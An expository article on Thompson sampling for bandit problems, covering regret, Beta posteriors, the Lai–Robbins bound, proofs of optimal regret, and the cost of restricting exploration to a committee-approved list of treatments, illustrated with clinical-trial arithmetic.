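# Thompson sampling with safe action sets: regret bounds and safe exploration in contextual bandits

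## Bandit problems, regret and how Thompson sampling works

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality while learning which is best. It is used for bandit problems, which are studied in statistics and machine learning and arise in clinical trials, online advertising and recommendation. Because some options may be too dangerous to try, researchers have built versions that choose only from a safe set, which people approve in advance or the algorithm extends as it gathers evidence. They measure the effect of this restriction using regret, the reward the algorithm loses compared with a better course of action.

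Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example of a gambler at a machine with several levers, each with its own unlisted odds, who can learn the odds only by pulling the levers. A clinic with three treatments for the same infection, A, B and C, faces much the same problem. Patients arrive one at a time, and each patient is a round. The treatments are the actions, or arms. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers within a week and 0 otherwise. Each treatment has a fixed recovery rate, its mean reward μ, which the clinic does not know. In general there are K actions and T rounds.

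The clinic observes only the outcome of the treatment it gave. If a patient recovers on A, the clinic does not learn how that patient would have done on B. If every round revealed the outcomes of all three treatments, the clinic could always give the one with the best record, because its choice would not affect what it learned. Since it sees only one outcome per round, it has to choose between giving the treatment that looks best now (exploiting) and giving one it knows less about, in the hope of treating later patients better (exploring).

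The greedy rule only exploits, always playing the action with the highest estimate so far, and it can get stuck. Russo and colleagues simulated three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in ten thousand runs of a thousand rounds each, and in some runs the greedy rule settled on an inferior action. Suppose it starts with the 0.7 action and gets two successes. The estimate for that action is now above 0.5, the starting estimate for the untried actions. Further plays pull the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the rule never tries anything else.

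Often the clinic also knows something about the patient before choosing a treatment, such as age or a test result. This information is called the context, and a bandit problem that includes it is a contextual bandit. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes this as the case in which observable contexts completely explain how the rewards change from round to round. With two age groups and three treatments, the clinic can run a separate bandit problem for each group, though each then learns only from its own patients. With many contexts this becomes impractical, and the learner needs a model that applies what it learns about one patient to similar ones.

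### Regret and its benchmark

Regret compares the learner with a benchmark. The most common benchmark is the single action with the highest mean reward, μ*. Write Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) for the gap of action a, and N(a) for the number of rounds in which the learner plays it. The regret after T rounds is then

R(T) = Σ Δ(a) · E[N(a)],

where the sum runs over all the actions and E[N(a)] is the average of N(a) over chance. Say the true recovery rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, and that out of 100 patients the clinic gives A to 60, B to 30 and C to 10. Its regret is 30 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 6, so on average six fewer patients recover than if everyone had received A. The clinic cannot work this out for itself, because it would need to know the 0.6. Regret is a quantity for the theorist, who proves that an algorithm keeps it small whatever the unknown rates turn out to be.

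Regret depends on the benchmark. Suppose the clinic may not use A, and gives B to 80 patients and C to 20. Its regret is 20 × 0.2 = 4 against B, the best treatment it may use, and 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.3 = 14 against A. The extra 10 comes from not being allowed to use A, which adds 0.1 per patient, and no amount of learning would reduce it.

Contexts also change the benchmark used to measure regret. Suppose half the patients are young and half are old. A cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old, while B cures 40% of the young and 60% of the old. The overall cure rates are still 0.6 and 0.5. A clinic that gives everyone A has zero regret against the best single treatment. Against the best treatment for each age group, it loses 0.2 expected cures per old patient, or 10 per hundred patients overall.

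### Why √T is good news

Theorems about regret mostly describe how it grows with T, using big-O notation. R(T) = O(√T) means that R(T) ≤ C√T for some constant C that is the same for every T. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write Õ(√T) when they also omit logarithmic factors.

If the regret were exactly √T, the clinic would lose 10 recoveries over 100 patients, 100 over 10,000 patients, and 1,000 over a million. The average loss per patient falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, since √T divided by T is 1/√T. So regret of order √T means the average loss per round goes to zero, even though the total keeps growing. A clinic that gives B to everyone has regret 0.1 × T, and still loses 0.1 per patient after a million patients.

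Chen and colleagues sketch where the square root comes from on the way to their proof. After N plays of an action, the error in its estimated mean is about 1/√N. The learner can tell that the action is inferior once this error is well below the gap Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² plays. Each of those plays adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 1/Δ. But an action with gap Δ can't add more than ΔT over T rounds. The worst case is therefore Δ = 1/√T, where both quantities equal √T.

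Big-O notation hides the constant, which can matter a great deal at the scale of a clinic. For the upper confidence bound algorithm, described further down, Chen and colleagues prove an expected regret of at most 8√(KT log(T²/δ)), where δ is a confidence parameter between 0 and 1. With three treatments and 1,000 patients, this bound exceeds 1,600 for every δ, although regret cannot exceed 1,000 lost recoveries. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 6,300, which is below the maximum possible regret of 10,000 but still loose. It is a worst-case figure, useful mainly for describing how regret grows.

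### Priors, posteriors and the Beta distribution

Thompson sampling uses Bayesian statistics to represent uncertainty about each recovery rate as a probability distribution over its possible values. The distribution before any data is called the prior, and the distribution after updating on the data with Bayes' rule is called the posterior. For yes/no rewards, the Beta distribution is the convenient choice. Beta(α, β) covers the numbers between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to x^(α−1) · (1−x)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α+β), and it gets narrower as α+β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely.

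If the true rate is x, a success has probability x, so after a success Bayes' rule multiplies the density by x. That raises the first exponent by one and turns Beta(α, β) into Beta(α+1, β). A failure multiplies the density by 1−x and gives Beta(α, β+1). Starting from the flat prior, an action with s successes and f failures has the posterior Beta(s+1, f+1), so the clinic needs to store only two counts per treatment.

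The flat prior isn't quite neutral. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) point out in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that it makes a 95% response rate as likely as a 50% one, and that two flat priors imply a difference between treatments with a standard deviation of about 0.41, far larger than most real treatment effects. A clinic with older records can count those patients in the prior. For example, 20 earlier patients with 8 recoveries give a prior of Beta(9, 13).

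### Thompson sampling step by step

In every round, with the flat prior, the algorithm does the following.

1. For each action, take its successes s and failures f so far and draw one random number from Beta(s+1, f+1).
2. Play the action with the highest draw.
3. Observe the reward, and add one to the successes or failures of the action played. The other counts stay as they are.

In a small example, treatment A has 3 successes and 1 failure, so its posterior is Beta(4, 2). Treatment B has had one patient, who recovered, so its posterior is Beta(2, 1). Both posterior means are 2/3, so a greedy rule cannot separate the treatments. Thompson sampling draws a value from each posterior and picks the treatment with the larger one. Beta(2, 1) has density 2x, so B's draw falls below a given number a with probability a². If X is A's draw, B's draw is therefore the smaller one with probability E[X²].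 The formula for the second moment of a Beta distribution gives E[X²] = (4 × 5)/(6 × 7) = 10/21, so Thompson sampling picks B with probability 11/21, or about 0.52.

B comes out slightly ahead because there is less data on it. If the next patient gets B and recovers, B's posterior becomes Beta(3, 1) and its chance of winning the following draw rises to 9/14, about 0.64. If the patient does not recover, the posterior becomes Beta(2, 2) and the chance drops to 2/7, about 0.29. As the counts grow, each further patient changes this chance less.

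The effect of uncertainty is easier to see when the means differ. Russo and colleagues consider an action with 600 successes in 1,000 plays, another with 400 in 1,000, and a third with 2 in 5. The third has a posterior mean of 3/7, or 0.43, so the greedy rule would ignore it. Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the prior and the data, which here is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. A cruder way to explore, called ε-greedy, plays a random action in a small fraction ε of the rounds. It would spend as many of those rounds on the second action, which is almost certainly inferior, as on the third, which might be the best.

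Russo and colleagues also warn against the common mistake of drawing a plausible outcome for each action instead of a plausible success rate. If the algorithm drew outcomes, 1 or 0, for the two actions with a thousand plays each, the worse action would draw 1 and the better one 0 in 16% of rounds (0.4 × 0.4), and more data would never reduce that.

The idea is older than the name "bandit". Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended the use of data, "however meagre, as a guide to action", and derived an exact formula for the probability that one treatment is better than another. Sokolova and colleagues reprint the formula, and for the counts of the worked case it gives (8 + 3)/21, the same 11/21. Thompson wanted to spare "individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". It is less clear whether his proposal already included random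 assignment. Don Berry, in the interview *Celebrating 70* (2012), notes that Thompson spoke of fixing the fraction of patients on each treatment until more evidence came in. Academics then largely ignored the method for decades. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, finally proved that its regret for yes/no rewards grows as slowly as possible.

According to *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025), Thompson sampling sends more patients to the better treatment on average. But when the treatments differ little, it can be more likely than coin-flip assignment to send more patients to the worse one in a single trial. Early chance results skew the allocation, and there is not enough signal to correct it. Trial designers sometimes make the allocation less extreme by raising each treatment's probability of being best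 to a power c below 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With two treatments and c = 0.5, a treatment that is best with probability 0.9 gets 75% of the patients.

### Upper confidence bounds

Upper confidence bound algorithms are the main alternative to Thompson sampling. Unlike Thompson sampling, they don't use a random draw, so they always make the same choice given the same data. For each action, they compute the highest mean reward still consistent with the data at some confidence level, then play the action with the highest value. Chen and colleagues compute this value as the observed average plus a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/N), where N is the number of times the action has been played. Because the bonus shrinks as N grows, the algorithm may choose an action because its average reward is high or because it has been played few times. They trace this principle, "optimism in the face of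 uncertainty", to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985.

The upper bound is an optimistic estimate, the most favourable value consistent with the data, and the lower bound is a pessimistic estimate, the least favourable one. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 0.64 for the action with 600 successes in 1,000 plays, but an interval of 0 to 1 for the action with 2 successes in 5. An optimist would therefore play the second action next, while a pessimist would avoid it. Optimism is usually better for rewards and pessimism for harms, so methods that must respect a safety constraint use both estimates.

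Exploration can do harm because the algorithm has to try actions whose effects it does not know. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) notes that identifying the best treatment requires giving every treatment to some patients. A wide posterior raises the chance of a high draw whether the uncertainty is about a possible cure or a possible poisoning. With a yes/no reward, a patient who dies and a patient who is still ill after a week are both recorded as 0.

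## What Thompson sampling with Beta priors guarantees

The number of patients Thompson sampling assigns to a worse treatment depends on how hard the treatments are to tell apart. In the clinic example, the true recovery rates are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The benchmark is the best single treatment, A, so μ* = 0.6, and the gaps of B and C are 0.1 and 0.3.

### Telling two rates apart

The gap alone does not determine how much data the clinic needs. For yes/no rewards the right measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two rates,

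d(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli reward rates a and b is zero when a = b and grows as the rates move apart. For B against A it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. For C against A it is about 0.184, which is about nine times as large.

The divergence measures how quickly a misleading result becomes unlikely as the number of patients grows. If a treatment's true recovery rate is b, the chance that at most a fraction a of n patients recover, where a < b, is no more than e^(−n·d(a‖b)). So the chance that a treatment as good as A looks as poor as B is at most 13% after 100 patients and 1 in 10,000 after 451.

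The number of patients needed for a gap of 0.1 depends on the two rates. Between rates of 0.8 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.0444, and about 207 patients are enough for the same certainty. In general, d(a‖b) is at least 2(a−b)², and it is close to that bound when both rates are near one half.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how little any reasonable algorithm can explore. "Reasonable" has a precise meaning here: whatever the true rates, the regret must grow more slowly than every positive power of T. The condition excludes rules like "always give B", which has zero regret in a clinic where B happens to be best and does badly elsewhere. For every algorithm that meets it, and every bad action a, the ratio

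E[N(a)] / ln T

is at least 1/d(μ(a)‖μ*) in the limit of large T. In plain terms, the algorithm has to play each bad action about ln T / d times. With 10,000 patients that means about 451 on B and 50 on C.

The reason is that the clinic needs data on B to rule out the possibility that B's true rate is slightly above 0.6. In a second clinic where B has that higher rate and everything else is the same, a reasonable algorithm must give B to almost everyone. Suppose that in the first clinic the algorithm tries B only half as often as the bound requires, n = ½ ln T / d times. Typical results from those n patients are about e^(n·d) = √T times as likely in the first clinic as in the second. So the same results have probability about 1/√T in the second clinic, and when they occur, the algorithm gives nearly all T patients another treatment even though B is best there. This alone adds regret of order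 √T, which violates the condition.

The regret is the number of plays of each arm times its gap, summed over the arms. For this clinic the coefficient of ln T is 0.1/0.0204 + 0.3/0.184, or about 6.5, so the unavoidable regret is roughly 60 lost recoveries over 10,000 patients and 90 over a million. Since the theorem describes the limit of large T, these figures indicate the scale of the regret and are not a strict lower bound at a given T.

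### Thompson sampling reaches the limit

Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that the regret of Thompson sampling grows only logarithmically. The coefficient in their bound is the square of Σ 1/Δ(a)², which for this clinic is over 12,000 before any constant factor, compared with 6.5 for the Lai and Robbins limit.

The sharp version came the next year. Kaufmann and colleagues, and then Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved for yes/no rewards and flat Beta priors that, for every small ε > 0,

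R(T) ≤ (1+ε) Σ Δ(a) · ln T / d(μ(a)‖μ*) + C,

where the sum runs over the bad actions and C depends on ε and the true rates but not on T. (The version of Kaufmann and colleagues has ln T + ln ln T in place of ln T, which makes no difference in the limit.) Divide both sides by ln T and let T grow. The constant disappears, and because ε can be as small as one likes, what remains is the Lai–Robbins coefficient. No reasonable algorithm can have a smaller one. For comparison, the bound that Agrawal and Goyal quote for UCB1, a standard upper confidence bound algorithm, has a leading coefficient of 8 Σ 1/Δ(a), about 107 for this clinic.

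The constant C can be large. Kaufmann and colleagues write out one part of it, which comes to about 1,900 plays for treatment B with ε = 0.1. The leading term, which grows with T, is only about 620 plays at T = 10,000. Raising ε shrinks C but increases the leading term. The theorem therefore describes long-run behavior very precisely but is not a reliable forecast for a clinic with a few thousand patients. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, Thompson sampling outperformed the best rival algorithms of the time, including ones that also reach the Lai–Robbins limit.

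All these results concern the average number of bad plays over many runs, but a clinic has only one run, and a few very bad runs can account for most of an average. *Thompson sampling: Precise arm-pull dynamics and adaptive inference* (Han, 2026) studies the typical run of a version with normally distributed draws and a noise level σ. The number of plays of a bad action, divided by 2σ² ln T / Δ², tends to 1 in probability. With σ = 0.5, about the spread of a yes/no reward near one half, a gap of 0.1 and T = 10,000, the formula gives 461 plays, close to the 451 above. When two treatments tie for best, their shares of the patients stay random however long the trial runs, and ordinary confidence intervals for their recovery rates are then wrong.

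### How the proof works

Agrawal and Goyal's 2012 proof counts bad plays of B separately by cause. It uses two thresholds between the true rates of B and A, say x = 0.53 and y = 0.57. A patient gets B for one of the following reasons.

1. B's observed recovery rate is above x, so B looks better than it is. With more data this becomes exponentially unlikely, and the expected number of such plays is a constant.
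2. B's observed rate is at most x, but its random draw is above y. After N plays the chance of this is at most e^(−N·d(x‖y)), because the posterior has narrowed. Once N passes ln T / d(x‖y), the chance is below 1/T in each round, which adds at most one more play over the rest of the trial.
3. B's draw is below y and B still wins, so A's draw must have been below y too.

Only the second cause grows with T. The third is the difficult one because it depends on how much data the clinic has on A. An upper confidence bound algorithm avoids this problem because a rarely played action keeps a large bonus, so the algorithm tries it again. Thompson sampling has no such bonus. If A had an unlucky start, its posterior is too low, and the clinic may keep giving B even though it knows B's rate almost exactly.

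The proof bounds this by comparing plays of B with plays of A. Let p be the chance that A's draw is above y. In a round where B's draw beats C's and lies below y, the patient gets A whenever A's draw is above y, and can get B only when A's draw is at or below y. So on average there are at most (1−p)/p such plays of B for every play of A. Since p changes only when the clinic plays A and gets a new result, the total for the third cause is at most the sum of the expected values of (1−p)/p, with one term for each play of A.

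Suppose the first four patients on A all fail to recover, which has probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. A's posterior is then Beta(1, 5), and its draw is above 0.57 with probability 0.43⁵, about 1.5%. The clinic may then give B to as many as 67 patients, on average, before it tries A again. Weighted by its 2.6% probability, this case adds only 1.7 patients to the expected total. Longer runs of failures add even less. The probability of j failures in a row is 0.4^j, while the wait grows like 1/0.43^(j+1), and the product shrinks as j increases because 0.4 is less than 0.43. Agrawal and Goyal carry out this calculation for every possible record of successes and failures, and the sum stays bounded as T grows.

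The remaining plays of B number ln T / d(x‖y), plus constants. Moving x towards 0.5 and y towards 0.6 brings d(x‖y) arbitrarily close to d(0.5‖0.6), which gives the factor 1+ε. This also makes the constants larger, because B's observed rate exceeds x more often and A's draw exceeds y less often.

Kaufmann and colleagues proved the same result differently. The usual argument for optimistic algorithms requires that the best action is hardly ever underestimated, but a Thompson draw for that action falls below its true rate about half the time, however much data there is. They therefore compared the draw with a level slightly below the true rate. They also proved that, for some b between 0 and 1, the expected number of rounds t in which the best action has had at most t^b plays is finite, so it keeps getting played.

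### The worst case over all rates

The logarithmic bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, but actions with tiny gaps add little regret per round, which is also the reasoning behind the √T rate. Agrawal and Goyal use this to derive a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. They split the bad actions at a gap of √(K ln T / T). Actions with smaller gaps add at most that much regret per round, or at most √(KT ln T) over T rounds. Each action with a larger gap Δ adds regret on the order of ln T / Δ, which is at most √(T ln T / K), and there are at most K such actions. Both parts are of order √(KT ln T), so the regret of Thompson sampling with flat Beta priors is O(√(KT ln T)) for every fixed set of true rates. This settled an open problem that Chapelle and Li had posed the same year.

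No algorithm can do better than order √(KT) in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is within a factor of √(ln T) of the optimum. *Achieving adaptivity and optimality for multi-armed bandits using Exponential-Kullback Leibler Maillard Sampling* (2025) still lists this factor for Beta priors in its survey of known results. For normally distributed rewards, the paper lists a factor of √(ln K), which is smaller whenever there are more rounds than actions.

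### Rewards between 0 and 1

The Beta update needs a success or a failure, but many rewards are neither. For example, a clinic might score each patient by the share of symptoms that have gone after a week. Agrawal and Goyal's 2011 paper handles such rewards by randomly converting each one to a success or a failure. If the reward is 0.7, the algorithm records a success with probability 0.7 and a failure otherwise. Averaged over patients, the probability of a success equals the treatment's mean reward μ, so the counts behave exactly as they would for a treatment with yes/no outcomes and recovery rate μ. Since regret depends only on the means, all the bounds above carry over.

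Replacing each score with a coin flip discards information. If every patient scored exactly 0.6 on A and exactly 0.5 on B, one patient on each would be enough to show that A is better. Thompson sampling with coin flips would still give B to about 450 of the first 10,000 patients.

### One instance or an average over a prior

The results so far concern instance regret, where the true rates are fixed and the flat prior is only part of the algorithm. Other results assume that the true rates are drawn at random from the prior that the algorithm uses, and average the regret over those draws. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that this prior-averaged regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1, including priors under which the actions are related. They also note that for some priors every algorithm has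 a regret of at least √(KT)/20, so the order √(KT) cannot be improved.

In their proof, the prior matters because Thompson sampling plays each action with the probability, given the prior and the data so far, that it is the best one. Any upper confidence bound computed from the data therefore has the same average value for the played action as for the best one. The average regret of a round is then the average amount by which the best action's true mean exceeds its upper bound, plus the average amount by which the played action's upper bound exceeds its true mean. Over T rounds, the first term adds at most 6√(KT) and the second at most 7.6√(KT).

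If the prior is wrong, this argument fails. Suppose a clinic has only A, which cures 60% of patients, and B, which cures 50%, and starts with the prior Beta(1, 99) for A, a firm belief that A almost never works. Once the clinic has learned that B's rate is about 0.5, A's draw exceeds B's with probability of about 0.5⁹⁹, or 1 in 10³⁰, so the clinic will practically never try A. Over a million patients it loses about 100,000 recoveries, five times the bound of 14√(KT) ≈ 19,800. This does not contradict Bubeck and Liu's theorem, which bounds the average regret over the prior, because this prior gives almost no weight to a world where A cures 60% of patients. Agrawal and Goyal's theorem covers that world, but only if the clinic starts from the flat prior.

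The constant 14 also makes the bound very loose. With K = 20 actions and T = 10,000 rounds, 14√(KT) is about 6,260, out of a possible 10,000, while the lower bound √(KT)/20 is about 22. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, soon gave a sharper bound of √(H·K·T/2) on the prior-averaged regret. Here H is the entropy of the best action under the prior, −Σ q ln q, where q is each action's prior probability of being best. H is never more than ln K, so this bound is at most 547 in the same example. Bubeck and Liu's bound is smaller only when H exceeds 392, which requires more than 10¹⁷⁰ actions.

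Russo and Van Roy show that the square of the expected regret in a round is at most K/2 times the information the round reveals about which action is best. The total information gained can't exceed H, the initial uncertainty about the best action, so the total regret is also bounded. A more informative prior lowers H and therefore the bound. If one of the 20 actions is best with probability 0.9 and the rest share the remaining 0.1 equally, H is about 0.62 and the bound falls to 249. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) applies the same argument to problems with a finite number of contexts, measuring regret against the best action for each context. The number of contexts multiplies the quantity under the square root, so having two age groups raises the worst-case bound by about 41%.

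In *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, Sellke and Valiant (2026) proved that if the actions are independent under the prior, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as any other policy, on average over the prior. A mistake is a round in which the learner does not play the best action, whatever the size of the gap. Unlike regret, this guarantee compares the algorithm with the best possible learner that also doesn't know the true rates.

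For a single round, the factor of 2 follows from one line of algebra. Suppose the actions are best with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the largest of which is q. The best policy errs with probability 1−q. Thompson sampling errs with probability 1 − Σ qᵢ², which is at most 1−q² = (1−q)(1+q), and so less than 2(1−q) unless q is 1. With probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18, the best policy errs with probability 0.18 and Thompson sampling with probability about 0.30. The proof is harder over many rounds because different choices reveal different information, so a cleverer policy might learn faster. The result confirms a conjecture from 2014, previously proved only for two actions, and an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the proof.

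### Knowing more in advance

The Lai–Robbins argument relies on an alternative problem in which the bad action is the best. Prior knowledge can exclude such alternatives, and the logarithmic term in the regret may then disappear. Bubeck and Liu consider two actions whose mean rewards are known, but not which action has which mean. The only alternative swaps the two means, and playing the good action is enough to rule it out. In this setting, a version of Thompson sampling has regret at most Δ + 578/Δ for any number of rounds.

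In *MINTS* (Wang, 2026), knowledge of the problem's shape gives a similar but smaller gain. The algorithm puts a prior only on which action is best, and scores each action by how well the data can be fitted if that action is assumed to be best. Without knowledge of the shape, its worst-case regret is of order √(KT ln K), and its long-run coefficient for normally distributed rewards matches the Lai–Robbins coefficient. If the actions are doses in increasing order, and the benefit is known to rise up to some dose and fall after it, only the doses immediately on either side of the best one contribute to the long-run coefficient. With ten doses and the best in the middle, two doses contribute instead of nine.

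## Restricting Thompson sampling to a fixed list of approved actions

People can also decide in advance which actions the learner may play. In a clinic, for example, a committee might approve some treatments and forbid the rest. In the simplest case, the approved set stays the same for all T rounds. The learner then has fewer actions to explore, but it can never play the best action overall if the committee excluded it.

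### Splitting the regret

Suppose the committee approves m of the K actions. Write μ* for the mean reward of the best of all K actions and μ_S for the mean reward of the best approved one. The exclusion cost is the difference μ* − μ_S. For every approved action a,

μ* − μ(a) = (μ* − μ_S) + (μ_S − μ(a)).

The learner plays only approved actions, so their plays add up to T. Multiplying both sides by E[N(a)] and adding up over the approved actions gives

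R(T) = T(μ* − μ_S) + Σ (μ_S − μ(a)) · E[N(a)].

The equation is exact, and its left side is the regret against the best of all K actions. On the right, T(μ* − μ_S) is the exclusion cost over all rounds, which the committee fixed before the first patient arrived. The summation term is the learning regret, meaning the regret against the best approved action, and only this term depends on the algorithm. The learning regret is zero if the committee approves a single action, and the exclusion cost is zero if the approved set contains the best action.

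The learner gets no data on forbidden actions, so its learning regret is the ordinary regret of a bandit problem with m actions, and the theorems of the previous section hold with m in place of K. In Agrawal and Goyal's logarithmic bound, the sum runs over the bad approved actions, and μ_S replaces μ* in the gaps and divergences. The worst-case rate for Beta priors, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives as √(KT ln T), becomes √(mT ln T). Bubeck and Liu's bound on the prior-averaged regret becomes 14√(mT). The factor of 2 for mistakes also carries over, where a mistake now means failing to play the best approved action. Sellke and Valiant show that this factor also holds when the number of rounds is random and unknown to the learner, as in a trial that may run out of money at any time, provided that number is independent of the unknown rates.

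No algorithm can avoid either part of the regret. A learner that keeps to the list loses at least μ* − μ_S in every round, so the regret grows linearly if the committee left out the best action. Bubeck and Liu's lower bound, applied to the list, shows that the learning part is at least √(mT)/20 for the hardest priors. If we add a forbidden action whose rate is always a fixed amount above the best approved rate, both losses occur in the same problem.

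### Five treatments, three of them approved

Suppose a clinic has five treatments with recovery rates of 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, the committee approves the first three, and 10,000 patients arrive. Giving every patient the best approved treatment instead of the best treatment overall lowers the recovery rate by 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, which means 2,000 fewer expected recoveries.

The leading term of the learning regret is ln T times the Lai–Robbins coefficient, computed here against the best approved rate, 0.50. For the other two approved treatments, d(0.45‖0.50) is about 0.0050 and d(0.30‖0.50) is about 0.0823, so the leading term is 9.21 × (0.05/0.0050 + 0.20/0.0823), or about 114 recoveries. If the committee had approved all five treatments, the clinic would be comparing the other four with the 0.70 treatment, and the same calculation would give about 90.

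Learning is harder on the shorter list because its two best treatments are close together. The clinic has to give the 0.45 treatment to about 1,840 patients to establish that it is worse than the 0.50 one, and those patients account for 92 of the 114 lost recoveries. When the 0.70 treatment is available, the clinic only has to learn that the other two are worse than it, not which of them is better. That takes about 68 patients on the 0.45 treatment and 106 on the 0.50 one. The worst-case bound, √(KT ln T), falls by 23% when the list goes from five actions to three, though. That bound is for the hardest possible rates, and the actual rates can be much easier for five actions than for three.

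The committee could have drawn the list differently. These are the losses over 10,000 patients, with only the leading term for learning.

| Approved treatments | Exclusion cost | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.50 | 2,000 | 22 | 2,022 |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 | 2,000 | 114 | 2,114 |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 |
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70 | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| All five | 0 | 90 | 90 |

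The regret from excluding actions is exact, but the learning regret figures omit a constant that can be large at this scale. Even if those figures were several times too low, exclusion would still cause most of the regret wherever it causes any. Adding the 0.70 treatment to the original list eliminates the exclusion regret and more than halves the learning regret, because a clearly best treatment makes the others easier to rule out.

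### When a short list gives more reward

In this clinic the short list loses at every horizon, so only safety could justify it. With many actions and few rounds, though, a short list can also give more reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret is √(KT) with all K actions and √(mT) + T(μ* − μ_S) with the list. The list is ahead as long as

T < ((√K − √m) / (μ* − μ_S))².

With K = 100 actions, m = 4 approved actions and an exclusion cost of 0.05 per round, the approved list has lower regret than the full set for up to (8/0.05)² = 25,600 rounds. Its advantage is largest at a quarter of that, 6,400 rounds, when its regret is 480 and the full set's is 800. By 100,000 rounds, regret is about 5,600 for the list and 3,200 for the full set.

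The 25,600 figure is very rough. Multiplying both learning terms by a constant C multiplies the break-even point by C², and the bounds of Bubeck and Liu only place C between 1/20 and 14, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 64 rounds to five million. The formula is more useful for showing how the break-even point changes. For example, halving the per-round loss from excluding actions quadruples the number of rounds for which the approved list does better.

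Zhou, Kozdoba and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families*, use the same split for a family of related problems, averaging the loss from excluding actions over the family. They also conclude that a short list is most worthwhile when T is small. To build the list, they repeatedly pick a problem from the family at random, solve it, and add its best action.

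One of their examples shows that the exclusion cost depends on the whole list and can't be calculated one action at a time. There are two equally likely situations. One action earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, another earns 0.9 and 0.1, and a third earns −0.1 and 1. Their averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45, so a committee that approves the two actions with the highest averages would pick the first two. Choosing the better of those two in each situation earns 0.55 on average, which makes the exclusion cost 0.45. If the committee approved the first and third actions instead, choosing the better one in each situation would always earn 1, and the exclusion cost would be zero.

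When there are enough good actions, even a random list can work well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T actions, where T is the number of rounds. If the mean rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of m random actions falls short of 1 by 1/(m+1) on average, so restricting the list adds about T/m regret over T rounds. The regret from learning which of the m actions is best grows roughly in proportion to m. These two sources of regret are about equal when m = √T, which is 100 random actions for 10,000 rounds. The regret of an upper confidence bound algorithm restricted to such a list grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. In the paper's simulations, random lists also reduced the regret of Thompson sampling, though a greedy rule on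 a random list did even better.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, analyse randomly chosen lists when several actions tie for best. Suppose 50 of 100 treatments tie for best. The chance that 15 treatments picked at random include none of them is below 1 in 32,000. Even if none of the clinic's 10,000 patients recovered in that case, this would add less than a third of a recovery to the expected regret. But the learner has to know roughly how many best actions there are, since an algorithm that is nearly optimal for one number does much worse than necessary when there are far fewer.

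These gains depend on how people choose the list. A safety committee removes actions because they might be harmful, so the remaining list is not a random sample. If stronger doses cure more patients but also poison more of them, the committee will remove the doses with the highest recovery rates.

### Approving a poor action or refusing the best one

Approving a poor action can lose far less reward than refusing the best one. Suppose the best approved treatment has a recovery rate of 0.50, and the committee is deciding whether to add another. If the new treatment has a rate of 0.30, approving it loses about 22 recoveries over 10,000 patients and only 34 over a million, because the clinic gives it less and less often. If its rate is 0.70, refusing it loses 2,000 recoveries over 10,000 patients and 200,000 over a million.

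Now suppose the committee thinks the rate is 0.70 with probability p and 0.30 otherwise. Refusing the treatment loses 2,000p recoveries on average, and approving it loses about 22(1−p), so approval is better once p exceeds about 1.1%. If only recoveries matter, the committee should approve almost any treatment that has some chance of being the best.

The calculation leaves out harm, which is the reason for having a list. The 22 lost recoveries come from giving about 112 patients the poor treatment, and if it is toxic, all of them are at risk. A treatment only slightly worse than the best is given to far more patients. The 0.45 treatment results in 92 lost recoveries but goes to 1,840 people. Because of the Lai–Robbins bound, the clinic cannot avoid this by using a better learning algorithm.

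### Masking and redrawing

The simplest way to restrict Thompson sampling to the list is to draw a rate for each approved action and play the action with the highest draw. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter choosing between routes when some roads are closed. The algorithm stays the same except that it takes the maximum over only the open routes.

The learner could also draw rates for all K actions and ignore, or mask, the forbidden ones. It would choose each approved action with the same probability, because the forbidden draws play no part in the comparison. This is also true if the prior links the actions, so that results on one change the beliefs about another, because the approved draws have the same joint distribution whether or not the learner also draws the others.

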